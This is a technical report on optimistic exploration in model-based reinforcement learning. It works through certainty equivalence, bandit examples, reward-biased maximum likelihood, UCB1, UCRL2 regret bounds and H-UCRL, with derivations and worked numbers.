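# Optimistic Action Selection in Model-Based Agents: When It Helps Exploration and When It Rewards Luck

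## How a model-based agent chooses actions, and where optimism enters

Optimistic action selection is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by collecting numerical rewards. The agent repeatedly chooses between the action that has earned the most reward so far and one it has little information about. An optimistic agent rates the unfamiliar action higher than its best estimate of that action's value, and so tries it. This can uncover a good action the agent would otherwise have missed, and if the action turns out badly, the agent loses reward only once while learning about it. However, some good results are pure chance, and an agent that counts on them keeps losing reward each time it tries the action again.

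### States, rewards and the world model

The usual formal setting is the Markov decision process. At each step the environment is in some state (the pieces on a board, the picture from a robot's camera), the agent takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, which is just a number, and a next state. The next state may be random, but its probabilities depend only on the present state and the action. A policy is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The return of a policy is the sum of the rewards it collects. Since that sum can vary from run to run, the agent aims at the expected return, the average over everything that could happen. For a policy π, transition probabilities p and T steps, this is

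$$J(p,\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,r_1 + r_2 + \cdots + r_T \;\middle|\; p,\pi\,\right],$$

where r₁ is the reward at the first step, r₂ the reward at the second, and so on.

A model-based agent does not know p, so it learns a substitute, called a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the model needs to reproduce only what matters for decisions, not every detail of the environment. A table of counts is enough for a small problem. At the other extreme, *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Ding, 2026) describes language models that learned from more than 10 million recorded interactions to simulate environments in seven domains, where other agents can practise.

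### One turn of the cycle

*Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) describes a routine that most current model-based agents share. The agent runs its current policy in the real environment and stores its observations, actions and rewards. It fits the world model to the stored data, then improves the policy on imagined trajectories, which are sequences of states and rewards that the model generates when the policy acts inside it. Most of the difficulty with exploration arises because the improved policy then acts in the real environment and determines which data the model gets next.

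*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) describes DreamerV3, a well-known agent of this type built from three neural networks. The world model compresses each observation into a short code and predicts the next code, the reward and whether the episode continues. The critic estimates the return to expect from a given state, and the actor chooses actions. Imagined trajectories run for only 16 steps, so the agent relies on the critic to estimate all later rewards. Those rewards matter a lot. DreamerV3 multiplies the weight of a reward by 0.997 for each step of delay, so a reward some 230 steps away still counts half as much as an immediate one. In the real environment, the agent samples actions from the actor without looking ahead. With a single configuration, DreamerV3 beat specialised algorithms across more than 150 tasks, and it was the first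 algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch, without human data.

Other agents use the model at the moment of decision. They simulate many candidate action sequences, take the first action of the best one, and plan again at the next step. Both designs search for high predicted reward in an imperfect model, and the search readily finds places where the model overestimates reward. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) calls this model bias or model exploitation, and explains that the errors accumulate along an imagined trajectory. One common remedy is to keep imagined trajectories short and start them from real states, which the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes as a useful compromise. A model-based agent can therefore be optimistic by accident, even without an exploration bonus.

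The cycle can also stop after one pass. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) fitted a model to a fixed dataset and trained the policy entirely inside it. Their agent, Dreamer 4, obtained diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training. Deliberate optimism has no benefit in that setting, because the agent can't test optimistic predictions in the game until learning is over. The case for optimism assumes that the agent can act, see the result and revise its predictions.

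### Acting on the best estimate

The plainest way to use a model is to fit it to the data and then act as if it were true. Control theorists call this certainty equivalence. At time t the agent picks the model that makes its data most probable, then the policy that earns most under that model:

$$\hat{p}_t = \arg\max_{p} L_t(p), \qquad \pi_t = \arg\max_{\pi} J(\hat{p}_t,\pi).$$

Here Lₜ(p) is the log probability that model p gives to the transitions the agent has seen up to time t, so a higher value means a better fit.

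Mete and colleagues observe that DreamerV3 and related agents work in much the same way, because the world model learns from real data while the actor learns only from imagined data.

It sounds sensible, and often it is. The trouble is that the policy chooses the data. Suppose the model underrates some action. The policy then avoids the action, no data about it arrive, and the underestimate stays where it was. Meanwhile the predictions for the actions the agent does take may become perfect, so nothing it observes looks wrong. (Control theorists proved in the 1970s that the process can settle for good on a poor policy.)

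The simplest case has one state and a handful of actions, called "arms", and is known as a multi-armed bandit. *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits* (Slivkins, Xu and Zuo, 2025) recalls the classic failure of a greedy agent, which always takes the arm with the best average reward so far. Every arm gives a reward of 0 or 1, and the agent starts with a single sample of each. If the best arm happened to give 0 and another arm gave 1, the agent never returns to the best arm, because the other arm's average stays above zero however badly it does. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* (2021) gives an example in which the greedy agent misses the best arm with probability at least 0.01, and with probability 0.81 loses nothing after the initial pulls. When it does miss the best arm, its loss grows every round without limit. *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) reports proofs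 that such failures still have a substantial probability even when the agent starts with many samples, and even when it is modestly optimistic.

Slivkins and colleagues characterize exactly when greedy choice works for problems with a finite set of possible reward functions. It keeps losses under control when learning the average reward of any inferior action is enough to prove that action inferior. For example, if the average rewards of two arms sum to a known number, measuring one also measures the other. Greedy choice fails with some positive probability when there is a "decoy", a false reward function under which a truly inferior action appears best and has the same average reward as it really does. An agent that has settled on that action will never see evidence against the false reward function.

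There are still good reasons to be greedy. Exploration gives up some immediate reward, and on a platform with human users, the person who gets the worse result is seldom the one who benefits from what the agent learns. *Be Greedy in Multi-Armed Bandits* also finds that greedy selection does very well when there are many arms, because the agent then explores a good deal without deliberately trying to.

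Most practical agents act greedily with some added randomness. DreamerV3 explores only through a small term in the actor's training that favours varied actions. This helps in easy cases, but the randomness is spread over both actions the agent knows well and actions it has never tried. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) note in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that a certainty-equivalent agent with random noise may need exponentially long to find the best policy. For example, if a reward lies behind 20 correct moves in a row, with two moves available at each step, random play reaches it about once in a million attempts.

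### Three actions

A small example separates the cases that matter. An agent has n rounds and chooses one of three actions in each.

| Action | What it pays | Expected reward on the first try | What one result tells about the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe action | 6 or 4, with equal chance on every try | 5 | Nothing |
| Gamble | 10 or -10, with equal chance on every try | 0 | Nothing |
| Untested action | Either always 10 or always -10; the agent gives each possibility probability one half | 0 | Everything |

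The safe action and the gamble come from *Addressing Optimism Bias in Sequence Modeling for Reinforcement Learning* (Villaflor, Huang and colleagues, 2022), which uses them to show how planners that treat actions and outcomes as one sequence end up choosing the gamble. This report adds the untested action.

On the first try, the gamble and the untested action each pay 10 or -10 with equal probability, so an agent that looks one round ahead has no reason to prefer either. After a first payoff of 10, the chance of another 10 is still one half for the gamble but 1 for the untested action, which pays the same amount every time. Over n tries, the gamble's total has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 10√n, so its average per try tends towards zero as n grows. The untested action's total is either 10n or -10n, so its average stays at 10 or -10.

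The two spreads have different sources. The untested action is uncertain because the agent lacks data. This epistemic uncertainty shrinks as the agent gathers data, and here a single try removes it entirely. The gamble is uncertain because the environment is random, and this aleatoric uncertainty remains however much data the agent has. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2025) warns that many exploration methods fail to distinguish the two, so an agent may keep visiting noisy but well-understood states indefinitely.

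A 10 from the gamble is a lucky outcome because it beats the action's expected reward by chance. A 6 from the safe action is also lucky, but only slightly. A 10 from the untested action reveals a controllable improvement, a rise in expected reward from 5 to 10 that the agent can repeat by choosing that action again.

A certainty-equivalent agent that enters its average estimates, 5, 0 and 0, takes the safe action every time and earns 5n in expectation. Compare a plan that tries the untested action once and then keeps whichever option is better. With probability one half the first try pays 10, the agent stays with the action, and its total is 10n. Otherwise the first try pays -10 and the agent goes back to the safe action for the remaining n - 1 rounds, which gives -10 + 5(n - 1), or 5n - 15. The average of the two is

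$$\tfrac{1}{2}(10n) + \tfrac{1}{2}(5n-15) = 7.5(n-1).$$

This is more than 5n when n exceeds 3. The two plans tie at 15 over three rounds, the trial leads 22.5 to 20 over four, and it earns 742.5 against 500 over a hundred. The threshold is 3 because a bad result loses 15 once (a -10 where the safe action would have averaged 5), while a good one gains 5 in every round.

O'Donoghue and colleagues use a closely related problem. One known action gives a reward of 1, one unknown action gives either 2 every time or -2 every time, and any number of distractors give slightly less than 1. If the unknown action is equally likely to be good or bad, trying it first is again the best plan when there are more than three rounds, since the ratio of loss to gain is still 3 to 1. Random noise explores poorly when there are many distractors, because an agent that picks actions at random, weighted by estimated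 reward, hardly ever tries the only action worth investigating.

The gamble is never worthwhile, however many rounds remain, because each try gives up 5 in expectation and a win doesn't change the odds of the next try. Suppose an agent mistakes the gamble for the untested action. It tries the gamble once, stays with it for good after a 10, and returns to the safe action after a -10. Its expected total is then 2.5(n - 1), less than half of what it would have earned by always choosing the safe action.

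Researchers usually score such plans by regret, the total reward lost over a period against always following the best policy. Over N episodes, with π* the best policy and p* the true transition probabilities,

$$R_N = \sum_{k=1}^{N}\left[J(p^*,\pi^*) - J(p^*,\pi_k)\right].$$

Over n rounds, always choosing the safe action has no regret if the untested action is bad and 5n if it is good, for an average of 2.5n. Trying the untested action once has regret 15 if it is bad and 0 if it is good, for an average of 7.5 however many rounds there are. Theorists look for regret that, like this, grows more slowly than time (sublinear regret), because the average loss per round then tends to zero. Regret that grows in proportion to time means the agent keeps making the same mistake.

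### Where the tilt can go

An optimism bonus is any amount an agent adds to its best estimate of an action's value. In the example, the agent tries the untested action if that action's bonus is more than 5. Designers have built the bonus into the reward, the choice among plausible models, or the training of the model.

The simplest place to add optimism is the reward. *SOMBRL* (Sukhija, Sferrazza and colleagues, 2025) plans with the average model but replaces the reward r with r + λσ, where σ measures the agent's ignorance about an action's outcome and λ sets the weight on σ. At λ = 0 the agent is greedy, and as λ grows without limit it ignores the task and only explores. If σ tracks ignorance, the untested action loses its bonus after one try, and the gamble never gets one because the agent already knows its odds. If σ tracks the spread of outcomes instead, both actions start with the same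 bonus and the gamble keeps its bonus for ever.

An agent can instead hold a set of models that its data do not rule out, and choose the policy and the model together so as to make the expected return as high as possible. Two models are plausible in the example. The more favourable one promises 10 from the untested action, so the agent tries it, and the result leaves only one model standing. The gamble has an expected reward of 0 under both. For large problems the joint search is expensive, and Sukhija and colleagues give this as a main reason for preferring the reward. The two approaches are closer than they look, however. Neu and Pike-Burke (2020), in *A Unifying View of Optimism in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, proved for problems with finitely many states that an agent which plans with the most favourable plausible model has an exact equivalent that plans with its estimated model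 and adds a suitable bonus to the values. (Posterior sampling, also called Thompson sampling, needs no bonus: the agent draws one model at random from its beliefs and acts on it, so here it would try the untested action after a delay of one round on average.)

The remaining place is the fitting of the model. Mete and colleagues revive a method from control theory, reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation (RBMLE), which chooses the model that maximises

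$$\frac{L_t(p)}{t} + \alpha(t)\,\max_{\pi} J(p,\pi).$$

The first term is the fit to the data, as in certainty equivalence, averaged over the t transitions. The second favours models that predict more reward, and its weight α(t) shrinks over time. The method takes little computation because it never estimates how much the agent doesn't know. It also deliberately gives up some of the model's accuracy; as *Physical AI* notes, updating a model to raise its own predicted reward would not necessarily make it physically more accurate. This does no harm for the untested action. The agent has no data on it, so "always 10" and "always -10" fit equally well, and even a tiny reward term tips the model towards 10. The agent does have data on the gamble, and models that depart from even odds fit those data worse, but the reward term can still favour such a model. If the balance between the two terms ever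 put the predicted chance of a 10 above three quarters, with the safe action still at 5, the agent would switch from the safe action to the gamble.

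## The case for acting on the most favourable plausible model

A certainty-equivalent agent soon corrects its estimate of an action it overrates, because it takes the action and sees the result, but it can go on underrating an action it never tries. The theoretical case for optimism starts from this asymmetry. If the remaining errors are all underestimates, biasing the estimates towards higher reward can cancel them, and new data will correct the bias wherever it is too large.

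### Why a fitted model errs on the low side

Mandl showed in 1974 that certainty equivalence finds the true model and the best policy if the candidate models all make different predictions for every action in every state. Every action then helps to tell the candidates apart. Mete, Singh and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this condition fails even for a two-armed bandit, since pulling one arm gives no information about the other.

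Borkar and Varaiya worked out in 1979 what happens without the condition. The estimates settle on some model p∞, with its optimal policy π∞, and this model is right about what follows from that policy:

$$p_\infty(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) = p^*(s' \mid s, \pi_\infty(s)) \quad \text{for all states } s, s'.$$

The equation places no condition on any other action. Control theorists call this closed-loop identification, because the agent identifies only the loop formed by the environment and its own policy.

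Mete, Singh and Kumar (2022), in *Augmented RBMLE-UCB Approach for Adaptive Control of Linear Quadratic Systems*, describe the same trap for machines with linear dynamics. Suppose x is the deviation from a set temperature, and it changes to ax + bu plus noise when the controller applies the input u. A controller that has settled on u = -x can learn only the difference a - b from its observations. If the true values are a = 1 and b = 0.5, then a = 2 and b = 1.5 fit just as well, and more data collected under the same rule won't distinguish the two pairs.

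Kumar and Becker (1982), in *A new family of optimal adaptive controllers for Markov chains*, noticed that the remaining error has a direction. From here on, let J(p, π) be the long-run average reward per step, and let J\*(p) be the most that any policy earns under model p. Then

$$J^*(p_\infty) = J(p_\infty,\pi_\infty) = J(p^*,\pi_\infty) \le J^*(p^*).$$

The first equality holds because π∞ is the best policy for p∞, the second because p∞ correctly predicts the reward of π∞, and the inequality because π∞ can't beat the best policy in the real environment. So in the limit, the fitted model may underestimate the achievable reward but can't overestimate it. In the example with three actions, an agent can believe forever that the untested action gives a reward of -10 if it always takes the safe action. But it can't keep falsely believing that the reward is 10, because it would then take the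 untested action and receive -10.

### Tilting the fit towards reward

Kumar and Becker's remedy was RBMLE, which adds the reward term α(t)J\*(p) to the average log-likelihood Lₜ(p)/t. The method works if the weight α(t) meets two conditions:

$$\alpha(t)\to 0, \qquad t\,\alpha(t)\to\infty.$$

Many papers, including *Reward-Biased Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Linear Stochastic Bandits* (Hung, Hsieh and colleagues, 2020), don't average the log-likelihood over t. Multiplying the whole averaged objective by t gives their form without changing which model is chosen. The weight on reward is then tα(t), which must grow without limit but more slowly than t. A weight of √t in those papers is therefore α(t) = 1/√t here, and a weight of log t is α(t) = (log t)/t. The literature looks more contradictory than it is because the weight rises in their notation but falls in ours.

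A model that mispredicts what the agent keeps observing loses a fixed amount of average log-likelihood. Because α(t) tends to zero, the reward term eventually becomes too small to make up for that loss. The limiting model therefore still correctly predicts the results of the policy in use, as under certainty equivalence.

The condition that tα(t) tends to infinity keeps the push strong enough to reverse the bias. Since RBMLE scores its chosen model pₜ at least as high as the true model p\*, rearranging the two scores gives

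$$J^*(p_t) \;\ge\; J^*(p^*) - \frac{L_t(p_t) - L_t(p^*)}{t\,\alpha(t)}.$$

The numerator is the amount by which the chosen model fits the data better than the true model does. A false model can fit better by luck, but the probability that its likelihood ever reaches 1/z times that of the true model is at most z. With a finite list of candidates, the numerator therefore stays bounded, and the ratio tends to zero as the weight in the denominator grows. In the limit, the chosen model predicts at least as much reward as is achievable under the true model.

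Suppose the best arm did badly in its first few tries, and a false model that underrates it now fits better than the true model by 4 units of log-likelihood. If the true model predicts 1 more unit of reward, an agent whose weight on reward stopped growing at 3 would keep the false model permanently. If the weight keeps growing, it eventually passes 4 and the agent goes back to the arm.

Putting both conditions together gives

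$$J^*(p^*) \le J^*(p_\infty) = J(p_\infty,\pi_\infty) = J(p^*,\pi_\infty) \le J^*(p^*).$$

The two ends are the same number, so everything between them is equal too, and π∞ is optimal in the real environment. The model may still be wrong about actions that π∞ never takes, but not in a way that makes the agent miss a better policy.

This is a strong result, and Kumar and Becker describe their controllers as matching the performance possible with full knowledge of the environment. But they measured performance by an average over infinite time, which no finite loss affects. An agent could waste its first million steps and still achieve the same average. Researchers began to study the method's regret only recently, and *Optimistic World Models*, by Mete and colleagues, used the method in neural networks more recently still.

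### Acting on the top of the range

Research on bandits reached optimism by another route. The agent leaves the fit alone, works out a range of values that the data allow for each arm, and acts as if the highest value in the range were true. UCB1 (for "upper confidence bound"), which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, introduced for rewards between 0 and 1, always plays the arm with the highest score

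$$\bar{x}_i + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln t}{N_i}},$$

where x̄ᵢ is the arm's average reward so far, Nᵢ is the number of times the agent has tried it, and t is the number of rounds. After 1,000 rounds the bonus is 1.18 for an arm with 10 tries and 0.37 for an arm with 100. It also rises slowly while the agent neglects an arm, so an arm that started badly always gets another chance.

The proof that this works is short. Suppose UCB1 plays an inferior arm whose expected reward is Δ below the best. Then at least one of the following is true:

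- the best arm's score has fallen below its true expected reward;
- the inferior arm's average exceeds its true expected reward by at least its bonus;
- the inferior arm's bonus is more than Δ/2.

The first two require a freak run of results. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average can stray from its expectation, puts the probability of each at no more than 1/t⁴ for any given number of tries, and these probabilities add up to a small constant over all rounds. The third stops being true once the agent has tried the arm 8 ln n / Δ² times, where n is the total number of rounds. The expected number of tries of an inferior arm is therefore at most

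$$\frac{8\ln n}{\Delta^2} + 1 + \frac{\pi^2}{3}.$$

Regret thus grows only with the logarithm of time. Lai and Robbins proved in 1985, under mild assumptions, that no strategy can make it grow more slowly. UCB1's constant is still larger than the best possible one.

An agent can also achieve a logarithmic bound without optimism. Auer and colleagues proved one for an agent that picks arms at random with a probability that falls as 1/n. In their simulations of 100,000 plays, that agent almost always beat the optimistic rules when it was well tuned, but its performance fell off quickly when it was badly tuned. It also requires a known lower limit on the gap between the best arm and the next best, whereas UCB1 requires only the range of the rewards. The random agent did worse when there were many inferior arms of differing quality, because it explores all of them equally.

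### From arms to whole environments

In a Markov decision process an action also determines where the agent goes next, so an optimistic model has to cover transitions as well as rewards. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010), in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning*, gave the standard algorithm, UCRL2, for an environment with S states, A actions and rewards between 0 and 1. It repeats four steps:

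1. Estimate the average reward and the transition probabilities of every pair of state and action from the counts so far.
2. Form the set of plausible models. For a pair with N tries, the average reward may differ from its estimate by up to √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / 2N), and the transition probabilities may differ from theirs by up to √(14 S log(2At/δ) / N), adding up the differences over all next states. Here δ is the risk of failure that the user accepts.
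3. Find the model in this set and the policy that together give the highest long-run average reward, to within 1/√t.
4. Follow that policy until the number of tries of some pair has doubled, then start again.

The last step keeps the agent from changing policy too often, since in the proof each change can lose some reward. With 10 states and 2 actions, UCRL2 replans at most about 370 times in a million steps.

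Step 3 sounds hopeless, because the set contains infinitely many models. Jaksch and colleagues solve it with extended value iteration. Ordinary value iteration starts with a value of zero for every state and repeatedly updates it to the best available sum of immediate reward and expected value of the next state. The extended version also chooses the most favourable reward and probabilities within the margins:

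$$u_{i+1}(s) = \max_a \left\{ \tilde r(s,a) + \max_{p \,\in\, \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,u_i(s') \right\},$$

where r̃(s, a) is the highest plausible reward and 𝒫(s, a) is the set of plausible transition probabilities. The inner maximum has a simple solution. Sort the next states by value. Add half the allowed margin to the probability of the best one, and take the same amount away from the worst, moving on to the next worst if that one reaches zero.

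Suppose an action leads to three states worth 10, 5 and 0, with estimated probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the margin is 0.4. The agent plans with the most favourable probabilities the data allow, so the procedure raises the first probability to 0.4 and lowers the last to 0.1, which lifts the expected value from 4.5 to 6.5. With a hundred times as much data and the same estimates, the margin is about 0.04, the probabilities become 0.22, 0.5 and 0.28, and the expected value is 4.7.

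One round of updates takes on the order of S²A operations, which is practical for a table of states but not for images from a camera.

### Why the losses stay small

The regret proof compares the reward the optimistic model predicts with the reward the agent earns. Suppose the true environment is in the plausible set, as it almost always is with margins of this width. The optimistic model is the best in the set, so its predicted average reward is at least the true optimum, apart from the small planning error. The agent's regret is therefore at most the predicted reward minus the earned reward.

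If the prediction comes true, the agent is earning at least the optimal reward, so it has no regret. If the agent earns less than predicted, the model must be wrong about some state-action pair that the agent is visiting. That error can't exceed the margins, and each visit adds data that narrow them, so repeating the same action can't keep producing the same shortfall.

We can quantify this by adding up the margins over time. The margin on a state-action pair's Nth try is proportional to 1/√N, and 1/√1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√N is about 2√N. When T steps are spread over SA pairs, the total is at most of order √(SAT). The transition margin contributes another factor of √S.

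A wrong prediction about where an action leads can also cost more than one step's reward, because the agent may land somewhere bad. Jaksch and colleagues measure this with the diameter D. For each ordered pair of states, take the average number of steps that the fastest policy needs to get from the first to the second; D is the largest of these numbers. Since the agent can get from any state to any other in D steps on average, and misses at most 1 unit of reward per step, a bad landing costs at most D. Multiplying the factors and keeping track of constants gives, with probability at least 1 - δ,

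$$\text{regret after } T \text{ steps} \;\le\; 34\,D\,S\sqrt{A\,T\log(T/\delta)}.$$

This regret is sublinear. They also proved that every algorithm has a regret of at least 0.015√(DSAT) in some environment of this size, so the dependence on T can't improve much. Later optimistic algorithms closed most of the gap between the two bounds. *Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Azar, Osband and Munos, 2017) matched the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, for tasks of fixed length, and *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities* (2019) extended this to any environment with a finite diameter.

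The bound describes how regret grows, but it is nearly useless for predicting how large regret will be. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so regret after T steps cannot exceed T. For 10 states, 2 actions, a diameter of 10 and δ = 0.05, the bound drops below T only after about 530 million steps.

UCRL2's regret bound assumes that the agent can see the state, that the numbers of states and actions are finite, and that the environment does not change. If the environment changes a known number of times, a version of UCRL2 that restarts on a schedule has regret that grows as T to the power 2/3, which is still sublinear. The bound also assumes a finite diameter, which rules out traps, the states an agent can never leave. Traps are much of the reason for caution.

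It also rules out states that the agent can never reach. *No-Regret Exploration in Goal-Oriented Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives an example in which such a state keeps UCRL2 from ever settling on the right policy. The agent has no data about the unreachable state, so it must allow that the state gives the maximum reward forever. The margin of error on the transition probabilities keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the plausible set always includes a model with a tiny chance of reaching that state. Over infinite time, a tiny chance of permanent maximum reward outweighs everything else.

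### A price or a limit on bad fit

RBMLE and confidence sets look like different ideas, but they solve nearly the same problem. A confidence set puts a limit cₜ on how much worse than the best-fitting model p̂ₜ a model may fit:

$$\max_p \; J^*(p) \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_t(\hat p_t) - L_t(p) \le c_t.$$

RBMLE has no limit and instead charges a price for every unit of bad fit:

$$\max_p \; J^*(p) - \frac{1}{t\,\alpha(t)}\left[L_t(\hat p_t) - L_t(p)\right].$$

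Mete and colleagues pointed out this correspondence for linear systems with quadratic costs. One direction holds for any set of models. Suppose the limit cₜ equals the shortfall in fit of the model RBMLE chooses. If another model within that limit predicted more reward, its penalty would be no greater, so RBMLE would have chosen it instead. The other direction can fail, because some solutions of the limited problem may not be optimal at any penalty weight. Neu and Pike-Burke used the same tool, Lagrangian duality, which replaces limits with penalties, to derive their equivalence between favourable models and bonuses.

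A single arm with normally distributed rewards of variance 1 makes both the similarity and the difference visible. After N tries with average x̄, the log-likelihood of a mean θ falls short of the best by N(θ - x̄)²/2. If the limit is ln t, the highest mean allowed is x̄ + √(2 ln t / N), which is exactly UCB1's score. With a price instead, the arm's score comes out as

$$\bar{x} + \frac{t\,\alpha(t)}{2N},$$

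the formula that Liu, Hsieh and colleagues (2020), in *Exploration Through Reward Biasing*, derived. A hundred times as much data cuts UCB1's bonus to a tenth and RBMLE's to a hundredth. RBMLE therefore favours barely tried arms more sharply and loses interest in familiar ones sooner.

The finite-time guarantees for RBMLE came late and require more prior knowledge. Liu and colleagues proved logarithmic regret for bandits, but only if the weight is large enough relative to the gap between the two best arms. The agent must know this gap or, in the normally distributed case, can estimate it as it goes. For Markov decision processes, Mete and colleagues proved logarithmic regret provided the agent knows which transitions are impossible and a lower limit on the probability of the rest. (UCRL2 also has a logarithmic bound when there is a definite gap between the best policy and the next.) The weight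 in Mete and colleagues' proof also depends on the gap between policies. With 10 states, 2 actions, a smallest transition probability of 0.1 and a gap of 0.1, the proof requires tα(t) to be more than 200,000 log t. Their simulations set it to only 10 log t, and RBMLE beat both UCRL2 and a form of posterior sampling on all three test problems.

For linear systems, Mete and colleagues combined the two approaches by applying RBMLE's penalty for poor fit inside a confidence set. The confidence set let them prove that regret grows roughly as √T, the best rate known for the problem. In simulations that included flight control of a Boeing 747 and of a drone, the combined method performed about as well as plain RBMLE and much better than the confidence set alone. The combined method and the confidence set alone picked models that were far apart within the same set. The combined method was only slightly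 ahead of a method that adds shrinking random noise to the controls, but that method has to start with a controller that keeps the machine stable. The gain in simulation therefore came from the penalty, while the proof relied on the confidence set, and no one had yet proved the same rate for the penalty alone.

### Optimism without states

All these results exploit the structure of bandits, Markov decision processes or linear systems. Sunehag and Hutter (2012), in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal*, asked how much of the argument still holds without that structure. In their setting, what happens next may depend on the entire history. The agent knows only that the true environment is on its list of candidate environments, and it discounts rewards by a factor γ for each step of delay.

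Suppose an agent has a finite list of deterministic environments that includes the true one. The agent picks the environment that offers the highest return, follows the best policy for it, and crosses off every environment that an observation contradicts. If its chosen environment is crossed off, it picks again from those that remain. Since the list is finite, the agent eventually stops crossing off environments, and from then on its chosen environment correctly predicts everything it sees. That environment offers at least as high a return as the true one, which is still on the list, and the agent actually receives that return. The agent is therefore acting optimally, even if its chosen environment is not the true one.

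Sunehag and Hutter could also count the mistakes. With m environments on the list, the agent is more than ε below the optimum on at most

$$m\,\frac{\log\left(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)\right)}{\gamma-1}$$

steps. For 10 environments, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about 460 steps. Serious losses can occur only shortly before a contradiction, and each contradiction removes at least one environment for good.

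A single observation rarely refutes a random environment, so the agent instead drops an environment when its likelihood falls below z times that of the best-fitting one. It might drop the true environment by bad luck, but with m environments the probability of this is at most z(m - 1), by the same limit on lucky false models that makes RBMLE work. If it keeps the true environment, the predictions of all the environments it never drops converge to the true ones for the agent's own policy, and the agent gets and stays as close to optimal as one likes. With 11 environments and z = 0.001, this happens with probability at least 0.99. If the agent also keeps a shrinking margin around each surviving environment, the result extends to infinite lists that are compact, roughly those in which a finite number of environments can approximate all the rest to any given accuracy. It can't extend to every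 infinite list, because no agent that discounts in this way is asymptotically optimal in every computable deterministic environment.

As Sunehag and Hutter note, an agent that simply maximises expected return under its own beliefs has no such guarantee, even when it gives every environment on a finite list some probability. In the example with three actions, suppose the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the untested action always gives a reward of 10, and a 90% chance that it always gives -10. With γ = 0.9, taking the safe action for ever is worth 50. Trying the untested action once, and then keeping the better option, is worth 0.1 × 100 + 0.9 × 35 = 41.5. The expected-return agent therefore never tries it, and if the action is in fact good, the agent stays suboptimal for ever. The optimistic agent tries it and is sure to end up with the best action, but by the first agent's beliefs,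 doing so lowers expected return by 8.5. Someone who trusts those beliefs has no reason to accept that loss. The theorem appeals to someone who doesn't trust them, or who cares about performance in every environment on the list and not just the average.

"Optimal" also means optimal from the agent's current situation onwards, so an agent that has entered a trap still satisfies the theorem if it acts as well as it can from there.

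### Why luck does no lasting harm

An optimistic agent is designed to overrate actions with random outcomes. Under these theorems, it still doesn't chase lucky results indefinitely, because its allowance for luck shrinks as the data grow.

The gamble, which pays 10 or -10 with equal chance, shows how quickly. Suppose the agent knows that the safe action averages 5, and has tried the gamble N times with equal numbers of wins and losses. To prefer the gamble, RBMLE needs a model with a chance of winning q above three quarters. Such a model predicts 20q - 15 more reward per round than the safe action gives, but its log-likelihood falls short of the best by

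$$\frac{N}{2}\,\ln\frac{1}{4q(1-q)}.$$

The shortfall grows with every try. Even with the most favourable q, the agent chooses the gamble only while N is below about 6tα(t). If tα(t) = ln t, it will have tried the gamble about 42 times after a thousand rounds and about 84 times after a million. Each try loses 5 on average, so the total loss after a million rounds is about 420, compared with the 5 million the safe action would have earned. UCB1, which makes weaker assumptions about the rewards, guarantees at most about 1,800 tries in a million rounds.

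An early lucky streak makes little difference to this, because it leads the agent to repeat the gamble until losses end the streak.

The conditions on the weight matter because if α stayed fixed at 0.2, 6tα(t) would be 1.2t, which is always more than the number of tries. The agent would choose the gamble in every round and lose 5 each time, even though its record of wins and losses plainly showed even odds.

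The set of candidate models matters just as much, because data can gradually weaken a belief in luck only if some candidate describes the gamble as random. If an agent's only candidates are "always 10" and "always -10", it takes a first win as proof of "always 10". A later loss rules out that model too, and the agent has none left.

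## Optimism limited to what the agent does not know

UCRL2 counts how often it has tried each action in each state, and the margin of error in its estimates shrinks as the count grows. A robot that reads its joint angles almost never meets exactly the same state twice, so its counts would hardly grow. Its world model has to estimate how far off its predictions could be, even in states the robot has never visited.

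Two kinds of model can estimate how much the agent does not know. A Gaussian process predicts from the similarity between a new situation and past data, and its margin of error widens as that similarity falls. An ensemble is several neural networks trained separately on the same data, and the difference between their predictions serves as the margin of error.

Many deep agents had such models by 2020. In *Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning through Optimistic Policy Search and Planning*, Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause (2020) objected that these agents separated ignorance from chance when fitting the model but ignored the distinction when planning. The agents chose the policy with the best average over both. Curi, Berkenkamp and Krause argued that the planner should average over chance, which the agent can't influence. Where the agent is ignorant, the planner should assume the most favourable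 possibility, since a trial will show whether that possibility is real.

### Imaginary controls

Curi and colleagues assume that the next state is an unknown function of the state and action, plus random noise ω that averages zero. For every state s and action a, the model gives a mean prediction μ(s, a) and an epistemic deviation σ(s, a), which measures how far the true function may lie from the mean. Their algorithm, H-UCRL (the H is for "hallucinated"), imagines the next state as

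$$s' = \mu(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma(s,a)\,\eta + \omega, \qquad -1 \le \eta \le 1.$$

The number β sets how many deviations the model may depart from its mean, and η is an imaginary control, one for each state variable. The algorithm repeats four steps:

1. Fit the model to all the data so far.
2. Find the policy for the real action a and the imaginary control η that together earn the most in imagined trajectories. Real actions carry their usual costs, and η is free.
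3. Run the policy in the real environment, where only a has any effect.
4. Add the new transitions to the data. The deviation σ shrinks in the states the agent visited, so η can shift the predictions there less next time.

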